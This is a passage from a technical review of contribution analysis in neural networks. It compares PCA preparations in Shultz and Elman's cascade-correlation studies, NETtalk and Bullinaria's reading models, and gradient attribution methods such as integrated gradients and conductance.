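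Any unit whose activation is always positive behaves partly like the bias. Suppose an input unit takes each integer from 0 to 9 equally often, and the target is positive on half the patterns whatever the integer is. The input's average sign-scaled contribution is 4.5w when the target is positive and −4.5w when it is negative. The target therefore accounts for 20.25w² of the column's total variance of 28.5w², or 71%, even in an untrained network.

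In Shultz and Elman's addition networks, the component scores formed three clusters, one for each correct answer. In their networks that compared products, the component separating "greater than" from "less than" had loadings from the bias and the inputs as well as from some hidden units. The bias could have had a loading only because of the target's sign. These networks had learned their tasks, or come close, so they distinguished the answers. But the clusters are weak evidence about how they did it, because the researchers had already put the answers into the data.

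### Continuous XOR

In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the output should be positive when exactly one of two inputs is high. The ordinary version has only four patterns, too few for a useful analysis, so Shultz and colleagues at McGill made a continuous version. The inputs x and y each run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which gives 100 patterns. The target is positive when one input is above 0.55 and the other is below it, so each quadrant of the input space has 25 patterns. They trained three networks, which needed five or six hidden units and 541 to 765 epochs.

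Shultz and Elman kept two components from the sign-scaled, standardised contributions. The scores formed four clusters of 25 points, one for each quadrant, but neither component had a clear role. The inputs and the target's sign can produce a similar picture without any hidden units. In a plain plot of x against y, the four quadrants fill a square and share edges. Multiplying both coordinates by the target's sign moves the two quadrants with negative targets to the opposite side of the origin, leaving four blocks that meet only at corners, if at all.

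Without the sign, standardised contributions gave a more readable result. According to Shultz and colleagues' summary, the first two components followed x and y, and the third separated positive from negative targets. The covariance matrix gave the same three distinctions in a different order. In the first of the three networks, the component that separated the targets came first, with 44.3% of the variance. The components for x and y had 26.1% and 25.6%, bringing the total for all three to 96.0%. Hidden units 2, 3 and 4 all had major roles in the first component. So on this problem the weights made only a modest difference, mainly by moving the distinction the network was trained to make from third place to first.

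Shultz and colleagues describe the x and y components as incidental features that the network came to represent while learning the task. Some of that variation was there from the start, because two columns of the table are x and y themselves, each multiplied by a weight. Patterns with a high x have positive and negative targets equally often, as do patterns with a low x, so the average z should be about the same for both groups in a network that has solved the problem. The same applies to y. This means the x and y components can have little net effect on z, although they hold 51.7% of the variance among the contributions. Their loadings must nearly cancel, presumably because some units' x-dependent contributions offset those of others. Shultz and colleagues could have tested this by adding up the loadings, but they plotted them without reporting the sums.

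### Comparing sums and products

The arithmetic networks were trained to compare the sum or product of two integers with a third number. One input was 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication, two held the integers, which ranged from 0 to 9, and a fourth held the comparison number, which went up to 19 for addition and 82 for multiplication. Two outputs coded the answer: targets of 0.5 and −0.5 meant "greater than", −0.5 and 0.5 meant "less than", and 0.5 for both meant "equal to". Each operation had 45 training problems with the answer "greater than", 45 with "less than" and 10 with "equal to". The researchers again trained three networks, which came very close to mastering the training problems in 1,000 epochs.

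In the first network, Shultz and Elman's preparation gave three components, which accounted for 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance. They separated the answers and operations only in combination. For example, components 1 and 2 were both needed to distinguish "greater than" from the other answers. None of the components represented the integers being added or multiplied.

Dropping the sign while still standardising didn't help much here. Shultz and colleagues report that the largest components mostly followed the inputs, while smaller ones each partly separated the answers and operations. No component isolated the "equal to" problems. This fits the algebra above, since in a network with four inputs and eight hidden units, standardising assigns a third of the total variance to the inputs, however weak their direct effect on the outputs.

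The covariance matrix gave a much simpler description. For the first network, Shultz and colleagues kept four components, which accounted for 88.9% of the variance:

| Component | Share of variance | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | The answer, from "less than" to "greater than" |
| 2 | 20.2% | Addition or multiplication |
| 3 | 10.6% | The first integer |
| 4 | 7.0% | The second integer |

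On component 1, the "equal to" problems fell in the middle, at least for addition. To interpret components 3 and 4, the researchers averaged the inputs of the 20 patterns with the most extreme scores at each end. The first integer averaged 8.25 at one end of component 3 and 0.55 at the other. The second integer averaged 2.00 at one end of component 4 and 7.55 at the other. The other two networks gave similar results.

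Of the four components, component 1 is the most convincing evidence that the network learned something. No input encodes whether a sum or product exceeds the comparison number, so the network had to compute it. The unscaled contributions also don't include the target. Component 2 is weaker evidence because the operation is one of the inputs. Contributions from that input were strongly associated with the component, so the component may partly repeat the input.

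### Two spirals

The three preparations gave the most clearly different results on the two-spirals problem. Its training set has 97 points on each spiral, and every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. The three networks in the covariance study had 12 to 16 hidden units and took 1,313 to 1,723 epochs to train.

Shultz and colleagues found that mirror-image points had opposite scores on every component. The training algorithm probably contributes to this. By symmetry, the errors at two mirror-image points should be equal and opposite, so an activation that is the same at both points has no covariance with the error. A candidate can therefore increase S only through the part of its activation that changes sign between the two points.

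This symmetry explains why Shultz and Elman couldn't separate the spirals. If a unit's activation is *a* at one point, it is −*a* at the mirror image. The target's sign also reverses, so the sign-scaled contribution is *swa* at the first point and (−*s*)*w*(−*a*) = *swa* at the second. Both spirals therefore have the same set of sign-scaled contributions, and no component can separate them, with or without standardising.

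Shultz and Elman's plots fit this account. The points they marked as having the most extreme scores came in mirror-image pairs. One end of their first component covered the northeast of spiral 1 and the southwest of spiral 2, and the other end covered the southwest of spiral 1 and the northeast of spiral 2. Multiplying each point's position along the southwest–northeast diagonal by the sign of its target would give the same arrangement. Shultz and Elman suspected that the sign was hiding part of the solution and suggested trying unscaled contributions.

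But removing the sign wasn't enough to separate the spirals. Shultz and Oshima-Takane tried unscaled, standardised contributions, and the scores again showed extensive symmetries. They left the results out of their paper because, as Shultz and colleagues later explained in a footnote, they "were not very clear". Mirror-image points no longer had to coincide, but standardising had removed the output weights, so the analysis could not favour the units that did most to separate the spirals.

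The covariance matrix produced the first separation. Six components accounted for 97.9% of the variance in the first network. Components 1 (40.7%) and 6 (6.4%) followed x and y, while components 2 (20.7%) and 4 (9.8%) together distinguished the spirals. When the researchers plotted the scores on components 2 and 4 against each other, a diagonal line through the origin put 22 of the 194 points (11.3%) on the wrong side. Each spiral had 11 of these points, because mirror-image points have opposite scores. The network itself classified all the points correctly, so the other components must supply the remaining information needed to separate the spirals. Some of those components covered particular regions of the spirals.

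The researchers chose the line and the pair of components knowing which points belonged to which spiral, so the 11.3% error rate is somewhat optimistic. Even so, this result is the best evidence in the three studies that the output weights matter to the analysis. It also shows again that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance for the task. The largest component followed x, which is little help in telling which spiral a point is on, since the spirals wind around each other three times.

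### Whether covariance is the better choice

Shultz and colleagues conclude that contributions should be unscaled and that the analysis should use the covariance matrix. The usual statistical advice doesn't quite settle the choice of matrix. *Simplifying multidimensional fermentation dataset analysis and visualization*, which applies principal component analysis to measurements of butanol production, recommends raw data when all variables have the same unit, and scaling when the units differ or the variances differ substantially. Contributions all have the same unit, that of z, but their variances can be very different.

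Standardising the contributions makes little sense given the purpose of the analysis. If one contribution has a much larger variance than another, the first unit's direct effect on the output changes much more from pattern to pattern. Contribution analysis is supposed to measure this difference, and standardising removes it. Standardised contributions also no longer add up to z, so the analyst has to undo the standardising to work out a component's effect on the output.

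Covariance doesn't solve the problem of cancellation, though. In the earlier example with output weights of 3, −3 and 1, the third unit alone determined the output, but the covariance matrix gave it only 5.3% of the variance. The correlation matrix gives it 33.3%, which is closer to the truth only by accident, because the unit gets the same share when the weights are 3, 3 and 1 and it explains less than 3% of the output variance.

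Sign-scaling shows whether a contribution helps or hinders, and Shultz and Elman themselves listed the loss of this information as a disadvantage of unscaled contributions. But principal component analysis is a poor way to obtain it, because centring subtracts the mean of each sign-scaled column, which is the unit's average push towards the right answer. It is simpler to calculate these averages directly, for all patterns or for a group of interest, and to use unscaled contributions for the components.

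Shultz and colleagues object to sign-scaling mainly because a network has no access to the targets when it computes an output. They also used the correct answers to label the points in their own plots, so this objection isn't decisive by itself. But sign-scaling moves the points, which labeling doesn't, and the examples above show how misleading the new positions can be.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. None of the three studies used the covariance matrix with sign-scaled contributions, so they test the effect of the sign only on standardised data. The studies also kept different numbers of components. On the arithmetic problem, Shultz and Elman kept three, which explained 72.3% of the variance, while the covariance study kept four, which explained 88.9%, and found the integers in the last two. Shultz and Elman might also have found some trace of the integers if they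 had kept more components. Because varimax rotation depends on how many components are kept, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the covariance matrix.

The researchers also judged clarity by eye, and they could recognise a component for "greater than" or for the x coordinate because they already knew the structure of the tasks. If a network had used a less obvious quantity, a component that captured it perfectly might have looked unclear to them. The spirals study reports how many points were misclassified, but there is no matching count for the earlier preparations. The researchers trained three networks per problem but give detailed figures for only one, though they say the others gave similar results.

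Shultz and Elman and the covariance study both suggested a more objective check, using the components to predict the effects of removing hidden units, but neither carried it out. Koene and Takane (1999), in *Discriminant Component Pruning*, took a related approach that doesn't rely on interpreting a plot. They pruned the matrices of summed contributions between a network's layers, requiring that the network still perform well on new inputs.

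## What the analysis showed in reading and language networks

Researchers knew the structure of the arithmetic and two-spirals problems in advance and could look for it in the components. English spelling is less regular. The letter "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have", so a network that reads aloud has to learn both a rule and its exceptions. Sanger did the first contribution analysis on such a network, a small version of NETtalk. Two earlier studies had examined the hidden activations of NETtalk itself.

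### NETtalk's hidden units

NETtalk converts a string of letters into a string of phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a seven-letter window that moves along the text one letter at a time. At each step the network has to output the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, exactly one of which is active: one unit for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Most of the output units represent features of articulation, so the sound "b" turns on the units for "voiced", "labial" and "stop". The other five represent stress and syllable boundaries.

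Much of the task doesn't need hidden units. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network with only direct connections from inputs to outputs got 82% of the phonemes right, while a network with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The standard NETtalk has no direct connections, so its hidden layer has to handle both the easy and hard parts of the task.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the phonemes right on those words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active on any one input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs (the letter "c" pronounced as "k", for example) and clustered the averages into a tree. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while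 the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different weights but almost the same tree.

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, looked more closely at a version with one output unit per phoneme. The network learned about 16,000 dictionary words and then got 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 new ones. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes, excluding trials the network got wrong, and correlated every pair of averages. Clustering again divided vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. This time the vowels split by where the tongue is in the mouth, first front against back and then high against low. The consonants mostly grouped by the letter that usually spells them.

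Rosenberg also ran a factor analysis on ten simple vowels, extracting the factors by principal component analysis and then applying varimax rotation. The phonemes were the columns of the table and the hidden units were the rows, the reverse of Elman's arrangement in that each loading belongs to a sound and not to a unit. Three factors held 68% of the variance:

| Factor | Share of variance | Vowels with the highest loadings | Rosenberg's interpretation |
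|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | "caught" (0.81), "father" (0.77), "bat" (0.75) | Tongue low |
| 2 | 22.4% | "boot" (0.91), "book" (0.90) | Tongue back |
| 3 | 22.4% | "beat" (0.81), "bit" (0.79), the "e" in "women" (0.68) | Tongue front |

The "e" in "women" is an anomaly because it is a central vowel. To test the interpretation, Rosenberg used the three loadings of each vowel to predict its textbook values for tongue position (front to back) and height. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.96 for both. Three predictors can fit ten points fairly well by chance, but they rarely produce a correlation that high.

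This network's output code did not indicate that the vowels in "beat" and "bit" are alike, but Rosenberg checked the dictionary and found that they are spelled alike. Both are often spelled with "e" or "i", while the vowels in "boot" and "book" are often spelled with "o" or "u". A factor analysis of these spelling frequencies, without the network, predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for height was only 0.79, which could be due to chance with four factors and ten vowels. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height may require several letters at once.

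The spelling result also reconciles the two studies on vowels, since grouping vowels by letter is largely the same as grouping them by tongue position. The studies probably differ on consonants because they use different output codes. Similar consonants share output features in the standard NETtalk but not in Rosenberg's version, and shared features encourage similar hidden activations during training.

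It also raises a doubt about how much of this structure the networks learned. Two phonemes that share a spelling often have the same input unit active in the middle of the window, so their average hidden activations would be somewhat similar even with random weights. The neighbouring letters could have a similar effect on the main division, because vowels tend to have consonants around them. Plate raised the same objection to Elman's averages. It also applies to the agreement between the three networks, since they all received the same text. Clustering the averages of an untrained network would have shown how much of the tree existed before training, but neither study reports doing this.

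Rosenberg's better evidence came from the network's mistakes, because they reflect what the network does. The clusters describe only its hidden layer and count each hidden unit equally, whatever its output weights. The network rarely confused vowels with consonants, and the vowels it confused with each other tended to be pronounced close together in the mouth. With so few errors, the fits to tongue position and height (0.87 and 0.85) narrowly missed statistical significance.

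### Sanger's smaller network

Sanger's study took the output weights into account by analysing slices of the contribution array. Shultz and Elman describe the procedure, and Bullinaria adds that the network had one hidden layer and that the study illustrated the advantages of analysing contributions. Neither summary gives the number of hidden units, the training words or the components. The summaries establish that Sanger applied the method to a reading network, but not which hidden units had local responsibilities and which shared theirs with others.

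The components of a sign-scaled hidden-unit slice can reflect the targets rather than the unit, and NETtalk's output code could make such components easy to misread. For example, the consonants "b" and "p" are stops, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the vowels in "bake" and "boat" as tensed. If a hidden unit has an activation of 1 on all four sounds and a weight of 1 to both the "stop" and "tensed" outputs, its sign-scaled contributions to those outputs are (1, −1) for each consonant and (−1, 1) for each vowel. Principal component analysis would find one component that perfectly separates the consonants from the vowels, although the unit responds to all four sounds in the same way.

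The division in this example comes entirely from the phoneme feature table that the researchers wrote. If Sanger's network used a similar output code, the components of a hidden unit's slice would partly reflect that table. One would need to compare them with the components of the unscaled contributions, or of the targets alone, before concluding that the unit distinguishes vowels from consonants.

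### Finding the direction a network uses

Bullinaria's reading network is a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters and 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task requires. Bullinaria wanted to model brain damage and needed a network that would not collapse when it lost a few units. It has two groups of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each group, so that a letter such as "x" can produce two sounds. NETtalk's designers had to line up letters and phonemes by hand before training. Bullinaria's network instead trains on whichever of a word's possible alignments it already fits best. Besides its training words, it pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up words correctly.

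As the background section described, clusters and principal components of the reading network's hidden activations grouped "give" with "gibe". The network's spare hidden units are only a small part of the reason. When Bullinaria trained a version with 30 hidden units, the first three components together held 37.7% of the variance instead of 24.1%, but exception words still fell into the wrong clusters. Another reason is that only 511 of the 12,744 training patterns (4%) have either the short "i" of "give" or the long "i" of "gibe" as their sound. The other 96% largely determine the components, so the distinction between those two sounds can be essential to the network and still account for little variance.

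Bullinaria then tried discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find the direction that best separates two groups of points. It measures success by the share of the variance along that direction that lies between the groups. With 160 words, the short and long "i" sounds scored 100%, but so did two randomly assigned groups, because almost any two groups of 160 points can be separated in 300 dimensions. With all 511 training examples, the share was 98% for the true groups and 61% for random ones. The direction also failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

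More data didn't solve the problem. Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words, found the best direction for them, and then adjusted it step by step until every item was on the correct side. This direction was still wrong, because the items near its dividing line were not the ones on which the network's outputs were nearly tied. The same procedure could also separate random groups.

The right direction can be calculated from the network's output weights without any search. It is the difference between the weight vectors of the short-"i" and long-"i" output units, because a word gets a short "i" when the short-"i" unit receives the higher total input. The adjusted direction classified all 14,766 items correctly but was at an angle of 63 degrees to this one. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angle was only 3 degrees. Bullinaria attributes the difference to the larger network's roughly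 270 spare units, whose irrelevant variation gave the procedure many ways to separate the groups.

A plot of total inputs can also show how close each decision is. Bullinaria plotted words by their total input to the two "i" outputs, and the ones nearest the dividing line tended to be exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". Training on similarly spelled words had moved them towards the wrong sound. If words nearer the line take longer to read aloud, the plot implies that people should be slowest on rare exception words, which broadly agrees with experiments.

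Damaging the network gave a further test of this account. When Bullinaria multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1, the hidden activations moved towards 0.5 and the points drifted across the plot in roughly parallel lines. Points near the dividing line crossed it first, so the network lost rare exceptions before regular words and tended to regularise them. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error, such as reading "pint" to rhyme with "tint". Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* reports that four other kinds of damage had similar effects, including removing connections and removing hidden units, but capping the size of the weights did not. No kind of damage reproduced phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read familiar words but not made-up ones.

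The clusters of hidden activations had misplaced "pint" by grouping it with "tint", but a damaged network tends to make the same kind of mistake. The clusters therefore showed which words the network treats as similar and would confuse if its finer distinctions failed. They were misleading only about how the intact network pronounces "pint", which can't be determined without the output weights.

Bullinaria's result is good evidence for including the weights, but it doesn't test contribution analysis itself. The projection reduces each pattern to one number, the total input, while principal component analysis keeps the 300 contributions separate and looks for groups that vary together. Bullinaria recommends this analysis for single outputs or single hidden units but doesn't report applying it to the reading network.

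The leading components may not place "give" correctly. The slice for the short-"i" output has a row for every pattern, but only 272 patterns (2%) call for that sound. Its largest components could mostly describe how the contributions vary across consonants, silent letters and other vowels, where the network only has to keep the output off. An analyst interested in "give" and "gibe" would do better to keep only the rows with one of the two "i" sounds and analyse each unit's contribution to the difference between the two outputs.

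### Learning "me" and "you"

Shultz and Elman wanted to understand cascade-correlation networks partly because psychologists were using them to model how children learn, including how they learn pronouns. A child whose parents call the child "you" and themselves "me" might conclude that "you" is the child's name, and some children do persistently call themselves "you" and other people "me". Hearing other people talk to each other should help, since the child can then notice that the same word refers to different people.

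*A connectionist model of the learning of personal pronouns in English* (Shultz, Buckingham and Oshima-Takane, 1994) simulated this with networks that had to produce "me" or "you" from the identities of the speaker, the addressee and the person referred to. *The learning of first and second pronouns in English* (Oshima-Takane, Takane and Shultz, 1999) concluded from learning speed and an analysis of what the networks had learned that overheard speech matters, as do the number of speakers and prior knowledge that all of them are people.

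Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane (1998), in *Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns*, extended the task to "he" and "she". Twenty networks learned only from speech addressed to the child, 20 only from overheard speech and 20 from a mixture. The researchers plotted the function each network learned instead of analysing contributions. For a given referent, such as the mother, they drew the output as a surface over all combinations of speaker and addressee, including combinations absent from the training set. Takane, Oshima-Takane and Shultz (1995), in *Network analyses*, had already treated the pronoun network this way, as an approximation to a nonlinear function.

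The surfaces made the reversal error easy to see. After the first phase of training, which covered only "me" and "you", the network trained only on child-directed speech produced "you" whenever the referent was the child and "me" whenever it was a parent, no matter who was speaking. The network trained on overheard speech used "me" correctly but extended "you" to people who were neither speaking nor being spoken to. Adding "he" and "she" in the second phase corrected the second network's mistake.

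In the third phase, the networks also had to produce pronouns for the child as speaker. Networks trained on child-directed speech needed another 458 epochs on average, compared with 31 for overheard speech and 11 for the mixture. The researchers concluded that overheard speech is crucial, and that learning the full set of pronouns helps a child get "me" and "you" right without correction.

For this problem, plotting the function was probably the better choice, because the question was which rule the network had learned and the plotted surface shows that directly. The surface doesn't show what each hidden unit contributes. A contribution matrix does, but only for the patterns, trained or untrained, that the analyst includes. Plotting was feasible because the network had only three inputs and each plot held one of them fixed, whereas NETtalk's function has 203 inputs and could not be plotted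 this way.

### Infants and artificial sentences

A more contentious model dealt with an experiment that Gary Marcus and colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants heard three-word nonsense sentences with a fixed pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). When they later heard sentences made of new words, they paid more attention to those that broke the pattern. Marcus and colleagues argued that the infants must have learned a rule with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", and that ordinary neural networks could not learn such a rule.

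Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, trained cascade-correlation networks to reproduce sentences on their output units, and used the remaining error to measure each sentence's novelty. They coded each three-word sentence as six numbers, two per word, which gave the sonority (vowel-likeness) of the word's consonant and vowel on a scale from −6 to 6. After training on one pattern, the networks made larger errors on new sentences that broke the pattern than on those that followed it. The average errors were 14.5 and 8.2 in the simulation of the first experiment, and the gap was smaller but still reliable in the other two (15.8 against 13.1, and 15.3 against 12.9).

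Shultz and Bale concluded that the infants' behaviour doesn't require explicit rules. They say the same about other abilities modelled with cascade-correlation networks, including conservation (Shultz, 1998), the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In all of these models, the network comes to behave as if it followed rules, although it stores none.

The networks didn't generalise perfectly, either. In the first experiment, the average error per sentence was 0.48 on the training sentences and 3.95 on new sentences with the same pattern. A rule with true variables would apply equally well to any words, so Shultz and Bale treat this gap as a prediction that could distinguish the two theories. Vilcu and Hadley argued in 2003 that the model had not really learned the grammars. Shultz replied in *Generalization in a model of infant sensitivity to syntactic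 variation* (2005) that Vilcu and Hadley's simulations had confounded the sentence patterns with other factors and lacked significance tests.

Contribution analysis seems well suited to a dispute about what a network has learned, and especially to these networks in one respect. Their output units are linear, so the contributions and the bias add up to the output itself, not just to its total input. But the components need careful interpretation. Shultz and Bale fixed the direct connections from inputs to outputs at zero, so the hidden units are the only sending units whose contributions vary. The networks had between 2.4 and 4.9 hidden units on average, depending on the condition, so they could have only a handful of components whatever they had learned. Finding few components would therefore not be evidence of a simple rule.

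No component of the training data could represent the ABA pattern, because the network is trained only on ABA sentences and the pattern never varies. The components would have to follow differences between the words. The pattern should appear in the loadings, since a hidden unit that raises the outputs for the first word would have to raise those for the third by about the same amount.

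## Measuring contributions when later layers are nonlinear

The analyses so far covered units that connect directly to an output, where a unit's contribution is exactly its activation times its weight. In a deep network, a unit in an early layer usually has no direct connection to the output. It affects the output only through later units, whose responses are nonlinear.

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its total input if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hidden unit with activation h reaches the output only through one ReLU, and the output is max(0, 2h − 3). An activation of 1 adds nothing and an activation of 2 adds 1, so no fixed weight multiplied by h gives both results. In a real network, the threshold of 3 would also shift with the activity of other units, so the same activation could affect the output differently for different inputs.

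Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) proposed contribution propagation, an early response to this problem that explains single classifications, in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*. The methods below use gradients instead.

### Activation times gradient

Write hⱼ for the activation of hidden unit j, and let y now stand for any single number the network computes. In a classifier, y is usually a logit, the total input to one output unit before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. The gradient ∂y/∂hⱼ is the rate at which y changes when hⱼ changes slightly and the other units in the layer stay fixed. One backward pass, of the kind used in training, gives this gradient for every hidden unit at once. The simplest general contribution is

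hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

If everything after the hidden layer is linear, the gradient is the weight wⱼ, and the formula gives wⱼhⱼ, which is Sanger's product without the sign.

The gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the current activations, so it can give a very poor estimate of the effect of a larger change. In the example above, the gradient at h = 2 is 2, which gives a contribution of 4, although the output is only 1. The gradient can also underestimate a contribution when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so its contribution is 0 even though the output depends entirely on x.

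A third problem is that the contributions can add up to the wrong total. If y = h₁h₂, the gradient is h₂ for unit 1 and h₁ for unit 2. Multiplying each gradient by the unit's activation gives a contribution of h₁h₂ for both units, so the contributions sum to 2y. One useful special case where they sum exactly to y is when the later layers consist of ReLUs without biases, because multiplying all the layer's activations by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number.

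### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid these errors by collecting gradients along a whole path. They choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move from it to the actual input x in a straight line. At each small step they multiply the change in each input by the gradient at that point. Adding up the steps gives the integrated gradient of input i:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

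These amounts sum to y(x) − y(x′) because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. This property is called completeness.

There are two ways to apply the idea to hidden units. Hidden-layer interpolation, which Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, credit to a 2022 paper by Lucas and colleagues, treats the hidden layer as if it were the input. If h and h′ are the layer's activations for the actual and baseline inputs, unit j's contribution is

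(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

The alternative keeps the straight line in input space and splits the gradient by hidden unit. By the chain rule, the effect of input i on y is the sum of its effects through each unit in the layer. Keeping only the part that passes through unit j, and adding over the inputs, gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced this quantity as conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* Melander and colleagues use the same formula in different notation. They credit it to a 2019 study of the retina, but that study cites the conductance paper.

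Calculating conductance from this formula was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the sum over inputs by noticing that it is just the rate at which hⱼ changes along the path. Conductance is therefore

∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

In practice, one moves the input towards its final value in steps. At each step, one multiplies the change in each activation since the last step by the current gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass per step, regardless of the number of hidden units.

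The simplified formula also shows that both methods add up gradients multiplied by changes in activation between the same two endpoints. Hidden-layer interpolation moves all the activations in a straight line, possibly through combinations that no input could produce, while conductance follows the curved path that the activations take as the input changes.

If the later layers are linear, the route doesn't matter. The gradient is wⱼ everywhere, so both methods give wⱼ(hⱼ − h′ⱼ), and with a baseline activation of zero this is again wⱼhⱼ. (A baseline input of zero isn't enough, because a logistic hidden unit with no input and no bias has an activation of 0.5.)

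Both methods are complete if every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. If some connections bypass it, as cross connections do, the layer's contributions may not include all of the change in y.

### The product example

For y = h₁h₂ and a baseline of zero, hidden-layer interpolation moves through the points (αh₁, αh₂) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of y with respect to h₁ along this line is αh₂, which averages to h₂/2, so unit 1's contribution is h₁h₂/2. Unit 2 contributes the same amount, and the two add up to y.

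Conductance also gives y/2 to each unit if the activations rise in proportion to each other. But suppose a single input x moves from 0 to 1, and the hidden activations are h₁ = x and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1). Both activations end at 1, but h₂ stays at 0 for the first half of the path.

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden-layer interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
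| Conductance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Conductance gives unit 2 more credit because unit 2 rises when unit 1 is already at least half active, so each step of its rise changes the product more. Yet the two units end with the same activation and are interchangeable in the product.

A common argument for integrated gradients, made by Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), is that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and give four sets of conditions that do single out particular methods. Even a correct uniqueness result for inputs wouldn't carry over to conductance, because conductance generally follows a curved path through the hidden layer. Dhamdhere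 and colleagues say they have no uniqueness result for conductance.

It also isn't always obvious how to divide the credit between inputs. For y = min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

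### Comparing contributions with ablation

Ablation can be used to check these measures, but which measure it supports depends on whether one unit or both are ablated. Setting either unit in the product to zero removes all of y, as activation times gradient predicts. Setting both to zero also removes all of y, which matches the sum of their integrated contributions. Activation times gradient therefore estimates the effect of removing one unit alone, while integrated contributions divide the total among the units.

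Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters one at a time in an image classifier and in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions. Using 100 inputs for each network, they correlated the changes in the output with several measures. One was internal influence, an earlier method that averages the gradient along the path but leaves out the change in activation.

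| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation alone is nearly useless here, which supports Sanger's original argument in much larger networks. Activation times gradient does best. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this result somewhat artificial, since removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. That is fair, but an analyst who wants to predict the effect of removing single units still has good reason to use activation times gradient, which takes less compute.

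Conductance did better than activation times gradient in another test. The researchers picked the filters with the highest average scores for each of five image labels and trained a simple classifier on only those filters. Over four sets of labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for five chosen by activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the difference was smaller, at 87.8% compared with 84.4%.

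Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients had no advantage over a simpler gradient method when they removed many units at once from a network that reads handwritten digits, although removing many units should favour integrated gradients. They reset the 10% of units that had moved furthest from their baseline activations, then compared the change in the output with the units' summed contributions. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network by special rules. They warn that the first two methods may not perform so similarly elsewhere, because the simple gradient fails when responses level off. Completeness guarantees the right total for the whole layer, but it does not guarantee an accurate sum for part of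 it.

### Choosing a baseline

In the product example, activations of 2 and 3 give y = 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), hidden-layer interpolation assigns each unit a contribution of 3. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 1.5 to unit 1 and 4.5 to unit 2. Since y is 0 at both baselines, the contributions add up to 6 either way, so we can't tell which baseline is better by checking the sum.

The baseline does not affect the principal components when the later layers are linear, because it subtracts the same amount, wⱼh′ⱼ, from every entry in a column, and centring removes this constant. When the later layers are nonlinear, changing the baseline can shift a unit's contribution by different amounts for different patterns. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers unit 1's contribution by h₂/2, which depends on the input. The components can change with the baseline,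 so the analysis is worth repeating with a second baseline.

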